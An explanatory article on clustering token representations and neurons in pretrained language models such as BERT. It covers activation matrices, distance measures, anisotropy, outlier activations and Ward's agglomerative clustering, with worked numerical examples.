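# Clustering neurons and representations in pretrained language models

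## What is clustered: words in context, neurons and their activations

A pretrained language model is a neural network that has learned to predict words from a large body of text. As it processes a sentence, it computes thousands of numbers, called activations, whose meanings nobody specified in advance. Clustering is one way to study them. A researcher runs many sentences through the model, records the activations, uses an algorithm to group similar ones, and tries to work out what the members of each group have in common. The groups may consist of words in context or of the network's neurons.

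### From a sentence to a table of numbers

The models are transformers, a type of network that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. BERT, a Google model that much of the clustering literature studies, has a vocabulary of 30,000 such pieces. Each token gets a starting vector, an ordered list of numbers. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), who built BERT, compute this vector as the sum of three learned vectors: one for the word piece, one for its position, and one that marks which of two input sentences it belongs to. Neighbouring words don't affect the starting vector, so "bank" as the fourth token starts with the same numbers whether the sentence is about a river or a loan.

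The model's layers add context to each token's vector. Each layer has two parts. The first, self-attention, computes for every position a weighted sum of vectors derived from the positions in the text, with larger weights where two positions match well by a measure the model has learned. This lets "river" change the numbers for "bank". The second, a feed-forward block, transforms the vector at each position separately, using the same weights at every position. After each part, the layer adds the part's output to its input and rescales the sum. The layer produces one new vector per token, the same length as the old one, and the next layer does the same with its own weights. BERT-base, the smaller of the two main versions of BERT, has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, so a ten-token sentence yields 120 vectors, or 130 with the starting vectors.

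How much context a word's vector can reflect depends on the model. In BERT, each token can attend to tokens on both sides, but in GPT models it cannot attend to tokens on its right. In "the bank raised its rates", BERT's vector for "bank" can reflect "rates", while a GPT model's vector depends only on "the bank". Clustering could therefore place this "bank" differently for the two models even if both have learned the same things about banks.

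A token representation is the vector that a layer produces for one token in its context. Stacking these vectors gives the activation matrix, which has one row per token and one column per neuron. Each cell holds that neuron's activation on that token. *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (Dalvi, Khan and colleagues, 2022) clusters words using about 210,000 tokens and treats each layer separately, so each layer has a matrix of about 210,000 rows and 768 columns. *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues, 2020) clusters neurons using roughly 44,000 tokens and puts the layers side by side in one matrix with 9,984 columns.

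Papers differ in what they put in the rows and columns. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, also use the term "activation matrix", but their rows are neurons and their columns are whole text samples. Each cell holds the average size of a neuron's activation over all the tokens in a sample, so the matrix has no separate values for individual words. They then divide the neurons and samples into matching groups at the same time.

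### Clustering rows and clustering columns

Suppose a very small model has four neurons, n1 to n4, and six tokens from six sentences give these invented values:

| Token in context | n1 | n2 | n3 | n4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *bank* (the river burst its bank) | 5 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| *shore* (they swam to the shore) | 4 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| *bank* (the bank raised its rates) | 1 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| *lender* (the lender wants its money) | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
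| *walked* (she walked home) | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| *ran* (she ran home) | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 |

Clustering words requires a distance between their rows, a number that is small when two rows are alike. A common choice is the squared Euclidean distance, which is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding cells. It is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 between the river *bank* and *shore*, and 16 + 16 + 1 + 1 = 34 between the two occurrences of *bank*. The river *bank* therefore belongs with *shore* and the other *bank* with *lender*, even though the two are spelled the same. *Walked* and *ran* are only 2 apart, and each is about 50 from every noun.

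Hierarchical clustering merges or splits groups step by step and records the steps as a tree. The agglomerative version starts with six groups of one token each and repeatedly merges the closest two. Here it joins the verbs first, then the two pairs of nouns, then all four nouns, and finally all six tokens. The researcher can cut the tree at any level to get the desired number of groups, called K. Cutting it into three groups separates river words, money words and verbs, while cutting it into two separates nouns from verbs. Once groups have more than one member, the method needs a rule for measuring the distance between them, such as Ward's rule, which the 2022 BERT study used.

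Flat clustering produces a single division of the rows, without a tree. Its best-known form, k-means, requires choosing the number of clusters, K, in advance. It assigns every row to the nearest cluster centre, which is the average of the rows in that cluster. The centre of the river pair is (4.5, 4.5, 4.5, 0.5). *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025) applies k-means to token representations from models trained on program code. A centre is a poor summary of a cluster that isn't compact. When Dalvi and colleagues assigned new tokens to the nearest centre among their BERT clusters, many went to the wrong cluster, which they attributed to the clusters' irregular shapes.

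A latent concept is a cluster of token representations that someone interprets as one distinction the model makes. The interpretation has to come from a person because the algorithm outputs only a list of tokens.

Clustering neurons means comparing columns instead. Each neuron becomes a vector with one entry per token, here six entries, and the usual question is whether two neurons rise and fall together. Pearson's correlation measures this:

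$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_t (x_t-\bar x)(y_t-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (x_t-\bar x)^2\,\sum_t (y_t-\bar y)^2}}$$

where $x_t$ and $y_t$ are the two neurons' activations on token $t$, and $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ their averages over all tokens. It runs from −1 to 1. In the table, n1 and n2 have a correlation of 0.83, both being high for river words and low for money words. For n3 and n4 it is −0.93: one is high for nouns, the other for verbs. All other pairs come out at exactly 0.

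Whether n3 and n4 belong together depends on the distance measure. In their 2020 redundancy study, Dalvi and colleagues used $1-|r|$, which ignores the sign of the correlation, reasoning that two neurons with a strong correlation of either sign encode much the same information. By that measure, n3 and n4 are the closest pair in the table, at 0.07. By squared Euclidean distance, they are the farthest apart, at 114, compared with 6 for n1 and n2 and 47 for each of the other pairs. The same data and algorithm would then give different groups of neurons, both valid, because the two distances measure different kinds of similarity.

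Columns have the practical advantage that neurons from different layers can be compared directly, because they all have values for the same tokens. A row from layer 3 and a row from layer 9 have the same length, but their cells hold values for different neurons, so the distance between them means little without further work.

### Two meanings of "neuron"

The literature uses "neuron" in at least two senses. The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) defines it broadly as a single dimension of the output of any network component. In the clustering work on BERT, the component is usually a whole layer, so a neuron is one coordinate of the layer's output. BERT-base has 768 of these per layer, or 13 × 768 = 9,984 in total, counting the embedding layer, which supplies the starting vectors.

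Other authors mean a hidden unit inside the feed-forward block. That block first expands its input to a longer vector, typically four times as long according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), then applies a simple non-linear function to each entry, and finally shrinks the result back. In the original design the function is ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. One can write the block's output as a sum over hidden units:

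$$\mathrm{FF}(x)=\sum_i m_i v_i + b,\qquad m_i=\mathrm{ReLU}(x\cdot k_i)$$

The vector $k_i$ determines which inputs switch unit $i$ on, $m_i$ is the unit's activation, $v_i$ is what the unit adds to the output when it is on, and $b$ is a constant. Many current models compute $m_i$ as the product of two terms, one of which acts as a gate. *From Neurons to Semantics* (2025) shows that the output is still a sum with one contribution per unit.

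In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) studied hidden units as pattern detectors. Their 16-layer model had 4,096 units per layer, or 65,536 in total, and a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the units in a layer. BERT-base has 3,072 units in each of its 12 layers, or 36,864 in total, almost four times the number of output coordinates. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) counted 86,016 units in just six layers of Llama-3.1-8B, a more recent model from Meta.

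A hidden unit makes one identifiable contribution to one layer, while an output coordinate holds a running total of contributions from attention and the feed-forward blocks in all the layers so far. So a finding that most neurons in BERT are redundant, if it concerns output coordinates, does not carry over to hidden units without a separate test. Dalvi and colleagues (2022) describe their method as clustering "hidden nodes", which can also mislead, because the method groups token representations, the rows of the table.

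### Polysemantic neurons and sparse autoencoders

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated patterns, so no single description fits them. Geva and colleagues had graduate students look at the 25 text passages that most strongly activated each of 160 neurons and note any pattern that occurred in at least three of them. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average. This suggests that neurons commonly respond to several patterns, though the average overstates the number of separate meanings, because two of a neuron's patterns may be closely related, such as military topics and passages that end in "bases".

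Superposition is a common explanation for polysemantic neurons. On this hypothesis, which *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) summarises, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving the features overlapping directions. But *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) points out that neurons may be polysemantic even in a network with random weights, so polysemantic neurons are not by themselves evidence of anything the model has learned.

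Sparse autoencoders are the best-known response. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network trained on the activations of the first, with the task of rewriting each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In a form close to that in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026), it turns an activation vector $h$ into a much longer code $z$ and then rebuilds $h$ from the code:

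$$z=f(W_e h+b_e),\qquad \hat h=W_d z+b_d$$

Here $f$ is a simple non-linear function. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and constants $b$ to make $\hat h$ as close to $h$ as possible while keeping nearly all entries of $z$ at zero. The columns of $W_d$ are the dictionary. Like clustering, the method needs no labels, but it can describe the river *bank* as partly "noun" and partly "near water", whereas the clustering methods described above put each vector into exactly one group. Shilov and colleagues object that the training objective rewards rebuilding the activations, which is a different aim from capturing what the model computes with them.

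### Why cluster at all

The older and more common way to find out what activations contain is to use a probing classifier. Researchers take sentences in which people have labelled every word, for example with its part of speech, and train a simple classifier to predict the labels from the activations. If it succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain the information, and the classifier's weights indicate which neurons carry it. However, the classifier may memorise the task instead of using information already in the activations, so researchers use control tasks to check for this.

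More basically, a probe can find only the distinctions in its labels. Standard part-of-speech labels put all numbers into one class. But when Dalvi and colleagues clustered BERT's token representations, the decimal numbers fell into two adjacent groups in the tree, one of percentages and one of sums of money. A probe for numbers would have succeeded without revealing this split. Researchers could train a probe to tell percentages from money, but only after thinking to look for that distinction.

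According to a survey by Sajjad and colleagues, clustering, unlike a linear probe, requires no labelled data but does require a person to say what each group means. That person can be wrong, or can see a theme in a group that formed for some other reason. In their assessment, neither method connects its findings to the model's predictions; BERT may, for example, separate percentages from money without using the difference to make predictions.

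That survey sorts methods for analysing neurons into visualisation, corpus-based, probing-based, causation-based and miscellaneous methods, and places clustering in the miscellaneous group. The entry on clustering covers only clusters of neurons. The survey discusses clusters of words later, among the open issues, as a way to move beyond categories that people defined beforehand.

The weakness the survey identifies is that someone has to choose K, the number of clusters. If K is too small, dissimilar neurons share a cluster, and if it is too large, similar neurons are separated. The same holds for words. In the invented table, K = 2 and K = 3 both give sensible groups, but K = 4 splits one of the noun pairs for no good reason. One can instead set a maximum distance within a cluster, as the 2020 redundancy study did, but then that limit has to be chosen. With a limit of 0.5 on $1-|r|$, the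 four neurons form two pairs. With a limit of 0.1, n3 and n4 stay together but n1 and n2 are separated.

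## Preparing the activations: text, layer, filtering and scale

Researchers choose the number of clusters by hand. Before clustering, they also decide which text to run through the model, which layer to record, how to treat words split into several tokens, which tokens to leave out, and whether to rescale the activations. These decisions can change which tokens end up together, but researchers often describe them in a paragraph or less.

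### Text and layer

A cluster can only contain words that occur in the chosen text. For their 2022 BERT study, Dalvi and colleagues randomly sampled 250,000 sentences from a 359-million-token collection of 2018 news. Later studies used text that people had already labelled. In *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024) clustered the training data of four tasks, including part-of-speech tagging and judging film reviews, to explain a model's predictions by pointing to related training examples. In *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2024) used the training sets of three word-labelling tasks to compare clusters with the labels.

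Both later studies worked mainly with fine-tuned models, which are trained further on one task after their general training. Fine-tuning changes the representations. Hawasly and colleagues found many more clusters in BERT's upper layers that matched the task's labels after fine-tuning than before, so their results for fine-tuned BERT may not hold for the original model.

The choice of layer matters because a word's vector depends more on context in deeper layers. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured how similar the vectors for one word are across different sentences in BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo, an older model that isn't a transformer. It used cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. After a correction for the similarity between random words, the average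 similarity fell with depth in all three models. Clusters from low layers should therefore tend to gather occurrences of the same word, while those from high layers should have a better chance of separating the two senses of *bank*.

### Combining word pieces

Most of these studies use one vector per word, even when the model splits the word into several pieces. They usually average the pieces' vectors, as Dalvi and colleagues and Yu and colleagues did. *To Word Senses and Beyond* (2024), which clusters word senses using the larger version of BERT, does the same. The main alternative is to keep only the last piece's vector.

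Suppose a model splits "shoreline" into "shore" and "line", with vectors (5, 1) and (1, 5). Averaging them gives (3, 3), which reflects both pieces. Using only the last piece gives (1, 5), and if "line" has a similar vector in "deadline" and "headline", the three words may cluster together because of their shared spelling.

Tokens in a GPT model cannot attend to later ones, so the vector for "shore" in "shoreline" cannot reflect "line", and averaging mixes in a vector for an incomplete word. Using the last piece's vector is therefore more reasonable for GPT models than for BERT. This argument rests on the models' design, and there is little direct evidence on how much the choice affects clusters. The closest evidence is from *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (Nastase and Merlo, 2025), which used 1,000 English sentences and four BERT-type models. Cosine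 similarities between averaged word vectors had much the same distribution as those between vectors for individual pieces. Averaging doesn't seem to distort the geometry much in such models, but the comparison doesn't cover representing words by their last piece.

### Which tokens to leave out

Researchers filter tokens mainly to save memory. The form of agglomerative clustering that Dalvi and colleagues used needs memory proportional to the square of the number of tokens. Their full sample of about 5 million tokens would have needed about 250,000 GB. They kept about 4% of the tokens, or about 200,000, which takes about 400 GB.

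| | Dalvi and colleagues, 2022 | Yu and colleagues, 2024 | Hawasly and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main models | BERT, not fine-tuned | BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-RoBERTa, fine-tuned; Llama-2 chat model as released | BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-RoBERTa, fine-tuned; Llama-2 as released |
| Text | News, about 5 million tokens | Training data of four tasks | Training data of three tasks |
| Dropped | Words seen once or more than 10 times; closed-class words | Words seen fewer than 5 times | Nothing for k-means |
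| Kept | About 210,000 tokens | Up to 20 random occurrences per word; every opening marker in sentence-level tasks | 797,000–923,000 words for k-means; samples of 220,000–250,000 for agglomerative clustering |
| Word pieces | Mean | Mean | Not stated |
| Layers | All; people labelled only the last | All; evaluation mainly on the last | Mainly 10–12 in BERT |
| Distance | Squared Euclidean | Squared Euclidean | Euclidean |
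| Rescaling | None described | None described | None described |

Closed-class words, such as "the", "of" and "and", belong to groups that gain few new words as a language changes. The opening marker is an artificial token at the start of each input. BERT-type models commonly use its vector to classify the whole text.

The first two filters keep very different words. A word with three occurrences passes only the 2022 filter, while a word with 500 passes only the 2024 one, where it contributes 20 vectors. Yu and colleagues nevertheless describe their settings as in line with the BERT study. Hawasly and colleagues describe the BERT study's filter in a third way, as dropping words seen fewer than 5 or more than 1,000 times. That version removed only half of their own Llama-2 data and still lowered their scores. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025)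 then adopted the 5-and-20 rule for its baseline clustering method. Reproducing "the Dalvi filter" therefore requires checking which version a paper used.

Ten occurrences in 5 million tokens is two per million, so the BERT study clustered only fairly rare words. News text has many rare names of people and places, so the filter probably raised the share of clusters made up of names. That share is therefore a poor guide to how much of BERT's representation space concerns names, though this doesn't make the clusters themselves wrong.

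Keeping 20 occurrences of each word avoids this bias but can miss uncommon uses. Yu and colleagues assume that a word has at most 20 facets, but 20 random occurrences will often not include them all. If a word has a particular sense in 5% of its occurrences, the chance of drawing none of them is $0.95^{20}$, or 36%. For a sense that appears in 1% of occurrences, the chance is 82%.

There is a better case for dropping punctuation and closed-class words if the aim is to study meaning. Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space*, kept punctuation and found it in most of their clusters. The main directions of variation within those clusters reflected the structure and style of the surrounding sentence. Dropping these tokens would be a mistake in a study of grammar, because more than half of the 48 part-of-speech tags that Hawasly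 and colleagues used cover punctuation or closed-class words, and no cluster could match those tags without the tokens.

### The narrow cone

A set of vectors is isotropic if it spreads evenly in all directions and anisotropic if it doesn't. Token representations are usually anisotropic. They tend to point in roughly the same direction, within a narrow cone.

Ethayarajh measured anisotropy as the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen words from different contexts, which would be 0 in an isotropic space. In GPT-2, this average was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 in the last layer. BERT's vectors were also generally more anisotropic in higher layers, though its last layer was less anisotropic than the one before.

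A component shared equally by all activations can raise their cosine similarity, but it doesn't change the Euclidean distances between them. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, so their cosine is 0, and their squared Euclidean distance is 2. Adding (10, 10) to both gives (11, 10) and (10, 11). Their cosine is now 220/221, or about 0.995, but their squared distance is still 2.

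An offset that all the vectors share can thus make unrelated words look nearly identical by cosine. Subtracting the overall mean removes the offset and can greatly change a clustering based on cosine. It doesn't affect the methods in the table, k-means and Ward's rule with Euclidean distance, because the distances between vectors stay the same.

Ethayarajh instead subtracted the average similarity of random words in the same layer from each score. If a word's occurrences have an average similarity of 0.95 but random words average 0.99, the word's vectors vary a great deal with context, despite the high raw score. The subtraction makes scores comparable across layers. It wouldn't help with clustering within a layer, because it lowers every pair's score by the same amount and so leaves their order unchanged.

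Anisotropy can also arise when vectors vary far more in some directions than in others. Centring doesn't remove this unequal spread, which affects Euclidean distance because directions with more variance contribute more to the distance.

Rajaee and Pilehvar examined whether the space looks more even from close up. They used k-means to cluster the tokens of a sentence-similarity dataset and subtracted each cluster's own mean from its members. Their measure of evenness was

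$$I(W)=\frac{\min_u F(u)}{\max_u F(u)},\qquad F(u)=\sum_i e^{u\cdot w_i}$$

where the $w_i$ are the token vectors and $u$ runs over a set of perpendicular directions computed from the data. A value of 1 means perfectly even. BERT started at 0.00005, reached 0.010 after subtraction of the overall mean, and 0.262 with 20 separately centred clusters. RoBERTa, a BERT variant with a different training procedure, went from 0.000003 to 0.015 and then 0.603. GPT-2 began at about $10^{-174}$ and stayed below $10^{-40}$ however many clusters they used.

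Much of the unevenness in BERT and RoBERTa therefore seems to come from the positions of the clusters. But the measure exaggerates this effect because it depends on the lengths of the vectors as well as their directions. For example, $I$ is 0.09 for four points at (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Shrinking the figure they form to a quarter of its size raises $I$ to 0.80 without changing its shape. Centring clusters also shortens vectors, and using more clusters generally shortens them further, so some of the rise from 0.010 to 0.262 would occur even if the clusters were as uneven internally as the whole set.

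### Can a space be both even and clustered?

Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh (2024) argue in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* that a set of points cannot both be isotropic and contain well-defined clusters. If they are right, making the space more isotropic before clustering destroys the clusters a researcher is looking for.

They measure evenness by comparing the variances along the data's principal directions, which are equal when the data is perfectly even. They measure clustering with the silhouette score, which is close to 1 when points are much nearer to their own group than to the next one. They argue that the two goals conflict, because a high silhouette score requires small distances within groups, while evenness requires large distances between all points, including those in the same group.

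A simple example goes against the general claim. Four small clusters are centered on (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), each consisting of four points at the corners of a square with sides of 0.2. The variances along the two axes are equal, so the set is perfectly even by the paper's measure, but it is also well clustered, with an average silhouette of about 0.83.

The proof goes wrong where it replaces equal variances with large total distance. Mickus and colleagues express evenness as the cosine between the list of variances $V$ and a list of ones, which for $d$ dimensions is

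$$\cos(\vec 1,V)=\frac{\sum_i V_i}{\sqrt d\,\lVert V\rVert}$$

Spreading points farther apart does not necessarily make their variances more even, because the sum of all squared distances between points determines only the numerator of the cosine. For example, variances of 10 and 0 have a larger sum than variances of 1 and 1, but their cosine is 0.71 instead of 1.

Having few, very tight clusters conflicts with having equal variance in every direction. If every cluster shrinks to a single point, K clusters can vary in at most K − 1 dimensions, so some directions have no variance when K is no larger than the number of dimensions. In BERT's 768 dimensions, 600 such clusters could not have equal variance in every direction, but 1,000 could. Actual clusters have internal scatter, which adds variance in some of the directions that would otherwise have none.

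Mickus and colleagues trained sentence and word vectors on four classification tasks and found that as the silhouette score rose, the vectors became less evenly spread across directions, with correlations between −0.81 and −0.98. Two of the tasks had only two or three labels for sentence vectors of 384 numbers, so tightly clustered vectors had to be spread unevenly. This may explain why the correlations are so strong. Mickus and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis concerns idealised conditions. Their results are good evidence that sorting vectors into a few classes makes them anisotropic, and weaker evidence about hundreds of clusters of token representations.

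A direction with high variance may separate the groups a researcher is looking for or obscure them, so evenness is not worth pursuing for its own sake in clustering. Rajaee and Pilehvar give an example with verbs. In BERT, two occurrences of a verb with the same tense but different meanings were on average 14.24 apart, closer than two with the same meaning but different tenses, at 14.87. After they removed each cluster's dominant directions, the distances were 10.50 and 10.32, reversing the order. The differences are small, but this step would remove a distraction for someone studying word senses and discard relevant information for someone studying tense.

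### When one coordinate decides every distance

The worst case of unequal spread is a single coordinate whose values vary far more than all the others. Suppose the invented model of the previous section has a fifth neuron, n5, with these values:

| Token | n1–n4 | n5 | n5 standardised |
|---|---|---|---|
| *bank* (river) | 5, 4, 4, 0 | 300 | −1.22 |
| *shore* | 4, 5, 5, 1 | 340 | 0.73 |
| *bank* (money) | 1, 0, 5, 1 | 310 | −0.73 |
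| *lender* | 0, 1, 4, 0 | 350 | 1.22 |
| *walked* | 3, 2, 0, 5 | 305 | −0.98 |
| *ran* | 2, 3, 0, 5 | 345 | 0.98 |

Adding n5 raises the squared distance between the river *bank* and *shore* from 4 to 4 + 40² = 1,604. The squared distance to *walked* rises only from 49 to 74, so *walked* becomes the river *bank*'s nearest neighbour. Cutting the tree into two groups gives {*bank*, *bank*, *walked*} and {*shore*, *lender*, *ran*}, which only separates low from high values of n5. The other four neurons have little effect because n5 accounts for 96% of the total variance. This happens because n5's values are spread out, not because they are large. If n5 were exactly 300 for every token, it would have no effect on these distances.

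Standardising each column means subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of typical distance from the mean. Every column then has a variance of 1. For n5, the mean is 325 and the standard deviation is 20.4. Once all five columns are standardised, the squared distance from the river *bank* is 4.95 to *shore* and 11.6 to both *walked* and the money *bank*. *Lender* is again closest to the money *bank*, and *ran* is closest to *walked*.

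A drawback of standardisation is that it treats every neuron as equally important. It increases the influence of a neuron with tiny random fluctuations just as it reduces that of n5, and if n5 had carried useful information, much of that would be lost too. In the example, n5 still accounts for more than three-quarters of the distance between the river *bank* and *shore*. Pearson's correlation, the measure for comparing neurons, already includes standardisation, so differences in scale between neurons are mainly a problem when clustering tokens.

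### Outliers in current models

Real models do have such coordinates. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), Timkey and van Schijndel first identified them in GPT-2 in 2021. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the literature distinguishes two cases. An outlier dimension is a whole column, like n5, with unusual values. A massive activation is a single cell with an enormous value, typically at one token position, often the start of the text. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes values that are hundreds or thousands of times the typical size and hardly change from one input to another.

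The largest activations vary widely in size between models. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran the same 5,000 texts through 27 versions of openly available models. In Google's Gemma-3-27B, the largest activation was about 696,000, while the median absolute value in the same token's vector was 31. The largest values in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models were between 122 and 956. Of the 24 versions in the main analysis, 20 had at least one activation above 100 and more than 1,000 times the median for its token. In 22 of the 24, the largest value occurred in the running total that passes from layer to layer, which is what most clustering studies record.

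The largest activation values also vary by layer. Chen and colleagues found that in Qwen2.5 they jump in the early or middle layers and then stay high, whereas in Gemma they build up more gradually. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that in layers with these large values, one or two directions can account for 50% to 90% of the variance, whereas hundreds are needed in models without them, such as Llama-3-8B. Clustering unscaled vectors from layers with large values would therefore be close to clustering on one or two numbers per vector.

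It is unclear whether future models will have the same problem. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* cites a 1.4-billion-parameter model in which a different training algorithm prevented the usual outliers. But *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reports that when small models were given a separate, protected channel for their output, the outlier formed again inside that channel.

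Standardising works for an outlier dimension, but it can do harm when a column contains a massive activation. Suppose a column has 999 values that are all 1 or −1, and a single value of 10,000 at the start of a text. The standard deviation is about 316, so standardising shrinks the difference between 1 and −1 from 2 to 0.006, and the column no longer helps to distinguish ordinary tokens. The researcher should remove the affected token before standardising.

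Dalvi and colleagues suggested in 2022 that taking the main directions of variance into account might allow a more controlled analysis. Leaving this out may have done little harm for BERT, since people could interpret most of the clusters. But in a model like Gemma-3, one coordinate can be 20,000 times the size of a typical one, so clustering the raw vectors without first checking the variance of each coordinate would be risky.

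## Agglomerative clustering step by step

Dalvi and colleagues used agglomerative clustering to find latent concepts in BERT. Each token starts in its own cluster, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the closest pair of clusters until K remain.

With about 210,000 tokens and K = 1,000, this takes about 209,000 merges. Another 999 would put all the tokens into one cluster. *Statistical Significance for Hierarchical Clustering* (2014) points out that the full tree of merges, or dendrogram, contains a division of the data for every K from 1 to the number of tokens. Cutting the tree at K clusters means undoing the last K − 1 merges. According to *Hierarchical Aggregation Clustering Algorithms Derived from the Bi-partial Objective Function* (2026), these algorithms need an outside criterion for where to cut before they produce a partition.

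### Ward's merge cost

The cost of a merge depends on the linkage, the rule that defines the distance between two clusters. Ward's rule, the one used on BERT, sets the cost of merging clusters A and B at

$$\Delta(A,B)=\frac{|A|\,|B|}{|A|+|B|}\,\lVert m_A-m_B\rVert^2$$

where $|A|$ and $|B|$ are the numbers of tokens in the clusters and $m_A$ and $m_B$ are their means.

This cost is exactly the amount by which the merge increases the scatter inside clusters. The scatter of a cluster is the sum of the squared distances from its members to its mean. After the merge, the members of A have a new mean, $m$, which lies between the old ones:

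$$m=\frac{|A|\,m_A+|B|\,m_B}{|A|+|B|}$$

Moving the reference point from $m_A$ to $m$ adds $|A|\,\lVert m_A-m\rVert^2$ to the sum of squares for A. There is no other term, because deviations from a cluster's own mean add up to zero. The same holds for B. The distance from $m_A$ to $m$ is a fraction $|B|/(|A|+|B|)$ of the distance between the two old means, and the distance from $m_B$ to $m$ is the remaining fraction, $|A|/(|A|+|B|)$. The total increase is therefore

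$$\frac{|A|\,|B|^2+|B|\,|A|^2}{(|A|+|B|)^2}\,\lVert m_A-m_B\rVert^2=\frac{|A|\,|B|}{|A|+|B|}\,\lVert m_A-m_B\rVert^2$$

Papers usually describe Ward's rule as minimising within-cluster variance. The average variance within clusters is the sum of squares divided by the total number of tokens. Since the number of tokens is fixed, the merge that increases the sum of squares least also increases the average variance least.

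The first factor in the formula penalizes merging large clusters. If two means are a distance of 1 apart, the formula gives 0.5 for merging two single tokens, 0.99 for adding a single token to a cluster of 100, and 50 for merging two clusters of 100. Ward's rule therefore tends to absorb isolated tokens early and keep large clusters apart. It may leave a big, fairly uniform group of words split across several clusters for this reason alone.

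The BERT study's text is a better guide to reimplementing its method than its pseudocode. The pseudocode picks the pair with the smallest "inner-cluster difference of combined cluster", which could mean the total scatter of the merged cluster instead of the increase in scatter from merging. For example, merging two wide clusters with the same mean adds no scatter under Ward's rule, but the literal reading would count all the scatter they already had.

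### Five points on a line

Suppose there is only one neuron, and five tokens have the activations 1, 2, 6, 7 and 15. The cheapest merges are 1 with 2 and 6 with 7, which cost ½ × 1² = 0.5 each. This leaves {1, 2} with mean 1.5, {6, 7} with mean 6.5, and 15. There are three possible merges:

- {1, 2} with {6, 7} costs (2 × 2)/4 × 5² = 25
- {6, 7} with 15 costs (2 × 1)/3 × 8.5² = 48.2
- {1, 2} with 15 costs (2 × 1)/3 × 13.5² = 121.5

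The algorithm chooses the first. The new cluster has mean 4, so adding 15 costs (4 × 1)/5 × 11² = 96.8.

The four merges increase the scatter within clusters by 0.5 + 0.5 + 25 + 96.8 = 122.8. This equals the sum of the squared deviations of the five points from their overall mean of 6.2, because the scatter within clusters is zero when every point is alone and equals the total when all the points are together. In *Ward's Hierarchical Clustering Method*, Murtagh and Legendre (2011) divide the total variance into a part between clusters and a part within them. Each merge moves its share of the 122.8 from the first part to the second.

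Cutting the tree at K = 3 undoes the last two merges and gives {1, 2}, {6, 7} and {15}, with a within-cluster sum of squares of 1. Cutting it at K = 2 gives {1, 2, 6, 7} and {15}, with a sum of 26.

### Single and average linkage

Other linkages use the distances between individual members instead of the cluster means. *Revisiting Agglomerative Clustering* (2020) defines single linkage as the smallest distance between a member of one cluster and a member of the other, and average linkage as the average over all such pairs. Complete linkage uses the largest such distance.

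For the five points, single linkage puts {1, 2} and {6, 7} at a distance of 4, the gap between 2 and 6. Average linkage puts them at 5, the average of 5, 6, 4 and 5. All three rules build the same tree with different heights:

| Merge | Ward's cost | Single linkage | Average linkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 and 7 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| {1, 2} and {6, 7} | 25 | 4 | 5 |
| {1, 2, 6, 7} and 15 | 96.8 | 8 | 11 |

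The cuts at K = 3 and K = 2 are therefore the same as before. The rules agree because the groups are compact and far apart.

They give different results on the points 0, 10, 21, 33, 46 and 60. Single linkage first merges 0 and 10, which are 10 apart. The point 21 then joins their cluster at a distance of 11, followed by 33 at 12, 46 at 13 and 60 at 14. At K = 2, before the last merge, the clusters are {0, 10, 21, 33, 46} and {60}. The point 46 is in the same cluster as 0, which is 46 away, but not 60, which is 14 away.

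The Stanford NLP Group calls this effect chaining in its online textbook. It happens because single linkage merges clusters based only on their two closest members, regardless of the shape of the resulting cluster. Among token representations, a few ambiguous uses of "bank" that lie between the river words and the money words could be enough to join the two groups.

Ward's rule and average linkage both form the pairs {0, 10}, {21, 33} and {46, 60}, then join the first two pairs, which gives {0, 10, 21, 33} and {46, 60} at K = 2. A chain's many distant members raise its average distance to the next point and pull its mean away from that point.

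Software doesn't need to go back to the vectors after each merge. It can keep a table of the distances between clusters and update it with the Lance-Williams formula, named after the statisticians who published it in 1967:

$$d(A\cup B,C)=\alpha_A\,d(A,C)+\alpha_B\,d(B,C)+\beta\,d(A,B)+\gamma\,|d(A,C)-d(B,C)|$$

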